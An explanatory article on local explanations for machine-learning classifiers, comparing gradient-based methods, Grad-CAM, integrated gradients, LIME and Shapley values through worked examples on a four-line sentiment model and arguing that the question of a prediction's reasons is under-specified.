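# Local explanations of text and image classifiers, and why "the reasons behind a prediction" is under-specified

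## What a local explanation is

A local explanation explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a single input. It is usually a marked-up copy of the input, such as a film review with a few words in colour or a photograph with all but one region greyed out. Developers use local explanations to trace a model's mistakes, and doctors use them to decide whether a suggested diagnosis is based on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, a lender that rejects a loan application must give the applicant its main reasons, even if a model made the decision.

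Demand for explanations grew as neural networks replaced older language-processing systems. Those systems mostly used rules, decision trees and other techniques that a person could follow, as Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues describe in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020). Neural networks often predict much better, but nobody can read the reasons for a prediction directly from their internal numbers.

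### Features and class scores

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as positive and negative reviews, or pictures of horses and pictures of cars. It is a function that takes a list of features and returns a score for each class. A feature is a unit of the input, typically a token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, or a pixel or a region in an image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman write S_c(I) for the score of class c on image I in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Their network distinguished 1,000 classes, so it returned 1,000 scores for each image. The prediction is the class with the highest score. Many classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

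An explanation normally covers one of these scores at a time. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on a photograph of an acoustic guitar and a dog. The network's top three classes were "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. For each class, they made a separate picture that kept only the patches that supported that class. The picture for "electric guitar" kept the fretboard, which makes the mistake look reasonable.

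### One prediction or the whole model

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all inputs. For some models, it differs little from a local explanation. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so each feature has the same weight for every input.

Neural networks have no such fixed list. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked at which parts of a picture led a network to the class "ship". For some ships it was the wheelhouse, for others the sails or the bow. When they averaged the maps for individual images, the most important region was the centre of the image. That average reflects where ships tend to be in photographs, but it doesn't show which parts mattered for a particular sailing boat.

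The same gap appears with tabular data. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a model that decides on loans. For one applicant, income may be enough to predict the decision, because almost anyone else with that income would get the same decision, whatever their age. But income may be a poor guide to the model's decisions overall, because for other applicants its effect depends on other features.

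Whether a local or a global explanation is more useful depends on who needs it. Calderon and Reichart point out in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) that a physician treating a patient needs a local explanation, while a scientist studying a disease is better served by a global one. Research on language has focused heavily on local explanations. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed, 46 explained individual predictions, though their survey was about explanations that justify predictions, which skews the count towards local ones.

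### Post hoc or built in

Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that was not built to produce explanations. The best-known example is LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues. It feeds the trained model many altered copies of the input, records the outputs, and fits a small linear model to them. The linear model's weights serve as the explanation.

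A built-in explanation is produced as part of making the prediction. In a decision tree, it is the path from the top of the tree to the answer. Neural networks can be designed to produce one too. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) combines a generator network, which selects some of the words in a text, with an encoder network, which makes the prediction from those words alone. The two are trained jointly, without labels showing which words to select. Training favors selections that are short, form coherent phrases, and still let the encoder predict correctly.

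Post hoc methods do not affect the model's performance and can be applied to systems already in use, which matters when a prediction has done harm and someone must account for it afterwards. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, make this case but concede the standard complaint that there is little reason to expect a true explanation from a model that wasn't designed to give one. Critics who make this complaint prefer to build models that are interpretable from the start. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified", and they hold built-in explanations to the same tests as any others. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), most of the techniques used on today's large language models are post hoc, so the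 choice between the two approaches seldom arises for them.

### Scores and highlights

Explanations that refer to the input's features come in two main forms. One gives every feature an importance score, a number for how much it counted towards the output. These scores are also called attributions, or saliency. The other form is a highlight, a subset of the features marked as what mattered, with no scores attached. For an input with d features, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) represents the scores as a vector φ of d numbers and the highlight as a set R of positions from 1 to d.

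The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues are an example of the first form for images. For a given photograph and class, the map is an image of the same size that shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the class score. Pixels with a larger effect appear brighter, and the bright pixels tend to cluster where the object is.

A beer review used by Lei and colleagues illustrates the second form. The reviewer gave the beer five stars for look and four for smell, and wrote several sentences about both. To justify a prediction of five stars for look, the model should select the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" but not the remarks about caramel in the aroma, which bear on a different rating. Lei and colleagues use the term "rationale" for a highlight offered to justify a label. Both people and models can produce rationales, and many datasets contain human ones.

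Scores can be turned into a highlight by keeping the k features with the highest scores and dropping the rest. A highlight can't be turned back into scores, because the conversion discards information, including the sign of each score. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A plain list of the symptoms that mattered would lose that difference.

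Other local explanations do not mark up the input. A counterfactual is an edited version of the input that gets a different output. Another method picks out the training examples that most influenced the prediction. A written justification gives the reason in ordinary sentences, so it can draw on facts that aren't in the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) includes one for a pair of statements, the first about a dog running on a track and the second about the dog running around his yard. The label is "contradiction", and the justification is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

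### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced its output. It is plausible if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful.

Durrett's university lecture *Interpretability* uses a toy model to show how a plausible explanation can differ from a faithful one. The model scores a review by adding up word weights, which are −1 for "the", −1 for "movie", +3 for "good", and 0 for "bad". It therefore gives "the movie was bad" a score of −2, which is correctly negative. Highlighting "bad" would satisfy almost any reader, but it would be false because "bad" contributed nothing to the score. A faithful explanation would highlight "the" and "movie", even though they look absurd as reasons.

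Trained models can also rely on features that have nothing to do with the object they label. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two image classifiers that both did well on a standard collection of photographs. For horse pictures, one classifier's heatmap was brightest over the horse and rider, while the other's was brightest over the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. The second heatmap is useless as a guide to recognising horses, but it was faithful to how the classifier worked. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's support for "horse" weakened sharply, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label switched from "car" to "horse".

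The implausible explanation was useful here because it exposed a fault that did not show in the accuracy figures. A plausible explanation that does not reflect what the model did is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and they think this may be the worst case. The judge cannot notice the mismatch, because reading an explanation only lets someone assess whether it is plausible. If people could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

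### Four lines of code and two reviews

It is tempting to conclude that the whole difficulty lies in not knowing what goes on inside the model. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, devised an example in which nothing is hidden. Their model reads a review and returns a sentiment score, on a scale where −1 is the most negative, 0 is neutral and 1 is the most positive. This is all of it:

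```
if the review contains "very good":  return 0.9
else if it contains "nice":          return 0.7
else if it contains "good":          return 0.6
else:                                return 0
```

Review 1 is "The movie was good, it was actually nice." It contains "nice" but not "very good", so the model skips the first line and returns 0.7 from the second. Review 2 is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." It contains "very good", so the model returns 0.9 from the first line without reaching the second.

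Which words in Review 2 are the reason for the 0.9?

"Very" and "good" are the obvious candidates, because the first line tests only for the phrase "very good" and the program stopped there without checking for "nice". Deleting "nice" from the review changes nothing. Deleting "good" lowers the score only to 0.7, because the second line then finds "nice", and deleting both words lowers it to 0. So "nice" would keep the score up if "good" were missing, which may matter to someone who asks why this review scores so far above neutral. No line tests for "very" alone, and the word adds nothing to the score without "good" beside it, so it is unclear whether "very" should get as much credit as "good", or whether it should get more or less than "nice".

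Review 1 raises a milder form of the same puzzle. "Nice" produced the score of 0.7, and the classifier did not use "good" in that run. But without "nice", "good" would have given the review a score of 0.6, well above the default of 0.

Camburu and colleagues defend two different answers for Review 2 as equally correct. One averages what each word adds to the prediction, and the other looks for a smallest set of words that is enough to produce it. They chose such a simple model because nobody knows the right answer in advance for a real neural network, so a strange explanation could always come from a flaw in the method. They expect the same problem in larger models, since neural networks sometimes learn to rely on simple combinations of words.

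### What "under-specified" means

The question "what are the reasons behind this prediction?" is under-specified because it leaves choices open, and each way of making them gives a different correct answer. Knowing more about the model does not help, since a reader can fully understand the four lines above and still be unable to settle the question about Review 2. The asker may need to specify what happens to a word when it is "absent", how to divide the credit between words that only have an effect together, what score they expected instead of 0.9, or how they will use the answer.

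Several authors have reached this view in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found the demand for faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed the methods that compute importance scores and concluded that all of them rely on assumptions, and that when two disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the problem to the explanations, which leave unclear what is being claimed about the model. A highlight on three words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they would be enough to produce it without the others, and one of these claims can be true while the other is false.

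Some answers are still wrong. "Movie" is not a reason for the 0.9 in Review 2, because deleting it makes no difference to what the program returns, whether or not other words are deleted too. Once someone has fixed the choices, an explanation is a statement about the model that is either right or wrong.

This openness has practical consequences in lending, where American rules require a lender to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but as Shanklin and colleagues note, the official interpretation doesn't prescribe a single way to choose them. It gives two methods as examples. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed, and the other is to use the average for all applicants. The same person could be furthest below the first average on income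 but furthest below the second on length of credit history.

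## Importance scores from gradients

The gradient of a function is the rate at which its output changes when an input changes slightly. If raising an input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03, the gradient for that input is 3. A gradient of −3 means the output falls by the same amount, and a gradient of 0 means it doesn't change. A classifier has many inputs, so its gradient is a list with one number for each.

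This list takes little computation for a neural network. Developers train neural networks with backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how each internal weight affects that output. The same algorithm can continue back to the input, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel or token.

### Saliency maps for images

Simonyan and colleagues justified their saliency maps by comparing a network with a linear model. A linear model's score for class c on image I is S_c(I) = w·I + b, with weights w and a constant b. The pixels with the largest weights, positive or negative, matter most. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. That function's weights are the gradient of the class score at that image, and the saliency map shows their absolute values. A pixel in a colour image has three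 gradients, for red, green and blue, and the map uses the one with the largest absolute value.

They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their network had learned from class labels alone, and its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network that wasn't trained to locate objects, but it shows only that the bright pixels tend to lie on the object. A faithful map of the horse classifier that relied on a source tag would have failed this test because it would have highlighted the tag instead of the horse.

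Gradient maps look speckled up close. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found a possible cause: when they changed a photograph imperceptibly, the gradient for a single pixel swung sharply, even though the network still classified the photograph correctly. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, averages the maps from many copies of an image, each with random noise added. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the results by eye because they had no correct map for comparison. They also conceded that the speckle might be accurate, since scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision.

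### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for convolutional image networks, takes gradients at a layer deep inside the network instead of at the pixels. Such a layer contains many pattern detectors. Each produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. In the networks they describe, the last of these grids measure 14 by 14 cells. For a class such as "tiger cat", the method has four steps:

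1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Replace negative values with zero.

Writing A_k for feature map k and α_k for its weight, the calculation is:

```
α_k     = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂S_c / ∂A_k(i, j)
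heatmap = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k ),   where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
```

Suppose there are two maps, with weights 0.5 and −1. A cell with values 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1 and stays in the heatmap. A cell with values 1 and 3 gets −2.5, which becomes 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because these cells probably belong to other classes. When they kept them, the heatmaps sometimes spread onto other objects. As a result of dropping them, a Grad-CAM heatmap cannot show evidence against a class.

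On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marked the cat for the cat class and the dog for the dog class. Guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method that modifies the gradient, produced almost the same picture for both classes. Grad-CAM also located objects somewhat better than plain saliency maps. For the network's top guess, its localization error was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for saliency maps. But Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid is too coarse to show the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat, so Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it by a guided-backpropagation map when they wanted fine detail.

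### From a vector to one number

A word can't be increased by 0.01, so gradient methods work on its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model learned in training to represent each token. The gradient has a separate value for each number in the list. The individual numbers in an embedding mean nothing to a reader, as *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out, so a method has to combine the gradient values into one score per word. Common choices are the length of the gradient, the sum of its values, and its dot product with the embedding, usually called "gradient times input".

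The choice can decide whether a word looks important at all. Take a token with the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 1):

```
length of the gradient:  √(0.5² + 1²)         ≈ 1.12
gradient times input:    2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 1   = 0
```

The word matters by the first measure but not by the second, and both calculations are correct. The gradient's length gives the largest effect that a small change to the embedding could have in any direction. Gradient times input covers only the direction that shrinks the embedding towards zero. Shrinking this embedding by 1% gives (1.98, −0.99), and the two effects on the output cancel out. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call the first quantity sensitivity and contrast it with the effect of the word that is actually there. A model can be highly sensitive to changes at a position in a sentence even if the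 word there contributed little.

Gradient times input is signed, so it can separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. It also matches how people read a linear model, where a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. But it gives a score of 0 to any input whose value is 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If the image format stores black as 0, every pixel of the ball gets a score of 0.

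Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found the same conflict in a trained model. They explained the sentiment that BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, assigned to a sentence containing the word "eastwood". That word ranked as the most important in the sentence by gradient length and the least important by gradient times input. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good reviews would not know what to conclude from these rankings.

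To see which ranking to trust, they added training examples in which invented tokens determined the label. They confirmed that the trained models followed these tokens almost perfectly, then measured what share of the tokens reached the top of each ranking. On BERT, gradient length found between 87% and 100% of the tokens, depending on the dataset and the rule, while gradient times input found between 29% and 59%. Averaging the gradient's values instead of taking its length found at most 46%. On LSTMs, an older kind of network, gradient times input usually did better than length. A method's good result on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

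### When the gradient is zero

All these scores share a weakness that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one input:

```
f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
```

A function with a single input x rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, would help only if the noise was large enough to push some copies below 1.

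This effect is called saturation. The gradient correctly shows that small changes at x = 2 have no effect, but it doesn't measure how the output changed between 0 and 2. Trained networks have flat regions too. Bastings and Filippova note that gradients can get close to zero when a model fits its data well. A word can then get a tiny score because there is already more than enough evidence for the prediction.

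### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by measuring the gradient along a whole path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or embeddings made of zeros. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature travelled:

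```
IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ] dα
```

F is the model's output, i is the index of one feature, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

That score equals the whole rise in the output because integrated gradients satisfy an axiom called completeness, which says that the scores of all the features add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, F(x) − F(x′). If only one feature differs from the baseline, it gets the entire difference, even if the output has saturated.

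Completeness also puts the scores in the same units as the output, which is useful when the output is a quantity such as an insurance premium. Developers can add up the scores for a group of features and report the group's share. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs for −3%.

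The axiom also provides a check on the arithmetic. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the path, and if the scores don't add up to the difference in output, the developer needs more points. Usually 20 to 300 points bring the total within 5% of that difference, but one translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from a baseline of 0 each to their actual values of 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. The first input is always the smaller along the straight path, so integrated gradients give it a score of 1 and the second input 0. Another method that satisfies completeness changes one input at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each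 input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The score of 0 could also mislead readers into thinking that changing the second input would have no effect, when lowering it from 3 to 0.5 would halve the output.

They did argue that the straight path is special because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved that several other sets of axioms do single out the method, but these proofs help only someone who already has a reason to want the axioms.

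### Review 2, by gradient and by path

The four-line sentiment model has no gradient because a review either contains "nice" or doesn't. We can give it one by keeping each word independently with some probability and treating the average score as the output. When every probability is 1, Review 2 gets its usual 0.9. If we lower the probability of keeping "very" to 0.99, the program falls through to "nice" in 1% of cases and returns 0.7. The average drops by 0.002, so the gradient for "very" is 0.2. The same reasoning gives 0.2 for "good" and 0 for "nice".

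Integrated gradients start with all three words at probability 0, where the score is 0, and raise the probabilities together. Early on that path, "very" and "good" are rarely both present, so "nice" often determines the score.

| Word | Gradient at the full review | Integrated gradients from no words |
|---|---|---|
| very | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| good | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| nice | 0 | 0.37 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0.40 | 0.90 |

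Depending on the method, "nice" gets either a score of zero or about three times the score of "very". The gradient measures how a small change to the review as written would affect the classifier's output. Integrated gradients average the effects of such changes along a path from a review without these words to the actual review. Saliency maps, gradient times input and Grad-CAM all measure the effect of a small change at the actual input, and SmoothGrad averages this effect over inputs very close to it.

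### Gradients on large language models

These methods date from 2013 to 2017, and researchers still use them on current language models. The main change is that they use the model's score for a particular next token instead of a class score. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models, uses gradient times input by default, partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per example. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, integrated gradients are also widely used, and software packages such as Captum make them easy to run.

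Integrated gradients need a baseline, and most language models have no natural one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask can serve as a baseline that represents missing information. Models that generate text from left to right usually lack this training, and a path that starts from zeros takes them through inputs they were not trained on.

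*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient methods on six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. The test erased the tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell, with a larger drop being better. On a word-prediction task with the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the change was −0.23 for random tokens, −0.69 for integrated gradients and −1.12 for gradient times input. Gradient times input, which needs less compute than integrated gradients, was clearly better there, but the two were almost level on the Qwen models. The paper also introduces its own methods, which use gradient length. Two of them measure changes in the whole set of next-token probabilities or in the model's confidence, instead of the score of one token. The better of these two significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12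 comparisons. Integrated gradients won one, on translation with the larger Gemma model.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (January 2026) adapt the idea behind Grad-CAM to language models. Their method, Grad-ELLM, applies it to attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. At each layer, attention adds up one vector per token, each multiplied by a weight. Grad-ELLM computes the gradient of the next token's score with respect to this sum. For each token, it multiplies the gradient by the token's weighted vector, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. It then combines the results across layers.

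Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on a Llama and a Mistral model. When they removed each word with a probability that depended on its score, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but by small margins. On Mistral it scored 0.520, against 0.517 for DeepLIFT, an older method that compares each neuron's activity with a reference value. On Llama it scored 0.919 against DeepLIFT's 0.887, but this lead came from one of the five datasets, and DeepLIFT was slightly ahead across the other four. Random scores reached 0.499 on Mistral, level with integrated gradients and above gradient times input. In the opposite test, which kept the high-scoring words, no method was consistently best.

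Another current method, AttnLRP, combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards and divides it among each layer's inputs by fixed rules. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP to score the tokens in long prompts.

Researchers also use gradients to score a model's internal components. They can check these scores by intervening on one component at a time, but that takes a separate run of the model for each component, while a single backward pass scores them all. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka attribution* that gradients can be an unreliable substitute for such interventions. Their method instead learns the scores through training. It repeatedly replaces the activity of lower-ranked components with activity from a different prompt and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original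 output. They prove that after a single training step, the expected scores are a version of integrated gradients. With full training, the method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating the components behind a model's behaviour, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

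## Importance scores from removing words or pixels

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the input. A more direct way to find out whether a word matters is to remove it, run the model again and see how much the output changes. This works on any classifier because it uses only the model's outputs, but it requires choosing which combinations of words to remove and what to put in their place.

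### Removing one feature at a time

Leave-one-out removes a single feature and records the change in the output:

```
score_i = f(x) − f(x without feature i)
```

Here f is the model's output and x is the input. For images, the procedure is usually called occlusion, and it covers one region of the picture at a time. A text of n words requires n + 1 runs of the model.

The four-line sentiment model gives Review 2, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", a 0.9. Removing either "very" or "good" lowers the output to 0.7, so each word gets an importance score of 0.2. Removing "nice" doesn't change the output, so its importance score is 0.

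Leave-one-out misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a review contains "nice" twice. Deleting either one leaves the other, so both score 0, even though the word is the only reason the review gets 0.7. In Review 1, "The movie was good, it was actually nice", "nice" scores 0.1 and "good" scores 0, which accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.7. To detect these substitutes, a method has to remove several words at once.

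### LIME

LIME removes random combinations of features, in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input, often thousands, and remove a random selection of features from each. In a text, this means deleting words. In an image, it means greying out superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
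4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from a list of 1s and 0s showing which features each copy kept. The coefficients are the importance scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

```
explanation  = argmin over g of  L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)
L(f, g, π_x) = Σ_z π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²
π_x(z)       = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)
```

Each z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of 1s and 0s, and g is the linear model. L adds up the squared errors of g. The weight π_x(z) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, at a rate set by the width σ. Ω penalises complicated explanations, and for text it caps the number of words.

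Only three words in Review 2 affect the output, so there are eight combinations to consider:

| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 0.6 |
| nice | 0.7 |
| very, good | 0.9 |
| very, nice | 0.7 |
| good, nice | 0.7 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 |

If all eight copies have equal weight, a word's coefficient is the average output of the four copies with the word minus the average of the four without it. The coefficient is 0.775 − 0.35 = 0.425 for "good", 0.375 for "nice" and 0.125 for "very".

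The closeness weights change these numbers. If every deleted word halves a copy's weight, "good" gets 0.36, "nice" 0.26 and "very" 0.16. If the weights fall so steeply that copies with two or more deletions hardly count, the results approach the leave-one-out scores, and the score for "nice" approaches 0. The importance of "nice" therefore depends on σ, which the user chooses.

LIME can expose bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

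They also acknowledge two limits. First, a linear model may fit badly even close to the input, though users can measure the fit and report it with the explanation. In Review 2, the equal-weight model predicts 0.65 for "very good" alone instead of the program's 0.9, because a sum of separate word scores cannot represent that "very" matters only next to "good". Second, some reasons do not correspond to any removable feature. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that the tint was responsible.

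LIME is also slow, because every explanation needs many runs of the model. *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne et al., 2019) reports that LIME took 64 seconds per pair to explain a small network's judgements about pairs of sentences. Reading off the network's attention weights took 0.01 seconds, but agreed less well than LIME with the words that people had highlighted.

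### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a gain among the players who produced it together. In an explanation, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added:

```
φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
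```

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is what feature i adds to S.

Three words can arrive in six orders. This is what "good" adds in each:

| Order | Output before "good" | Output after "good" | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
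| good, nice, very | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The additions total 2.5, and dividing by six gives 0.417. The same calculation gives 0.367 for "nice" and 0.117 for "very", and the three values add up to 0.9.

| Method | very | good | nice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
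| Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| LIME, each deletion halves the weight | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.125 | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.925 |
| Shapley value | 0.117 | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.90 |

The Shapley values equal the integrated gradients for this review. To see why, suppose each word arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. At moment α, each of the other words has already arrived with probability α, which gives the same mixture of reviews as point α on the integrated gradients path.

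The Shapley value became popular in machine learning partly because of a theorem by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered all explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores satisfy completeness, as integrated gradients do.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input scores 0.
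- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

They called the resulting scores SHAP values. Exact calculation is rarely practical, because n features have 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a million for a sentence of 20 words. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed several approximations. Kernel SHAP samples combinations and fits a linear model, like LIME, but replaces the closeness weights with a formula. A copy that keeps k of the n features gets this weight:

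```
weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the linear model to match the classifier's output exactly on the empty and the complete input. In Review 2, the other six copies all get a weight of 1/3, so the fit differs from the equal-weight fit only in requiring these two exact matches. It returns the Shapley values.

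SHAP values are quicker to compute for some models. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Deep SHAP speeds up the calculation for neural networks by combining Shapley values with DeepLIFT.

The theorem takes v(S) as given, so it does not specify what input the model should receive in place of an absent feature. That choice can change the scores completely. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that the versions in use differ so much that they render "the uniqueness result meaningless".

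### What goes in the gap

Deleting a word to measure its importance can change the meaning of the sentence. For example, deleting "not" from "The film was not bad" leaves "The film was bad", which is fluent and means the opposite. A good sentiment model's score will drop sharply. That drop shows how the model responds to the opposite opinion, not how it would respond if it had no information about the missing word.

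A mask token keeps the word's place and marks it as unknown, but this helps only if the model has learned what the token means. Setting the word's embedding to zeros also keeps the place, though no real word has that embedding. A word drawn at random from the data might produce "The film was Tuesday bad." A language model would fill the gap with likely words, such as "so" or "really", and sometimes with "not" again. Averaging the classifier's outputs over these fill-ins shows how much difference "not" makes compared with the words that usually appear there.

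Removing pixels also requires choosing a replacement. A grey patch removes the original pixels but adds a sharp-edged shape that may itself look like an object. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps colours and outlines, so it tests only whether the detail matters. An image model can fill in a plausible background, such as grass where a dog was sitting, but the result then depends on which background the model generates.

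Removing a word can also change how a model interprets the remaining words. Camburu and colleagues illustrate this with a rule-based model that scores the opinion of smell in a beer review. It assigns each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it assigns "peculiar" to the smell and returns −0.3. If "Tastes" is blanked out, smell is the only aspect left, so the model assigns "horrible" to it as well and returns −1. "Tastes" therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", even though "peculiar" is the word that describes the smell.

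### Two copies of one feature

The choice of replacement matters most when features carry the same information. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. A model takes two features, A and B, and returns A, ignoring B. In the data, A and B are always equal, and they are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the credit to divide between A and B is the difference, 0.5.

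One option is to draw the absent feature from the data without regard to the feature that was kept. This goes by the name of marginal or interventional replacement. The other is conditional replacement, which draws the absent feature only from cases that match the kept one. The two differ when only B is known:

| Features kept | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
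| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

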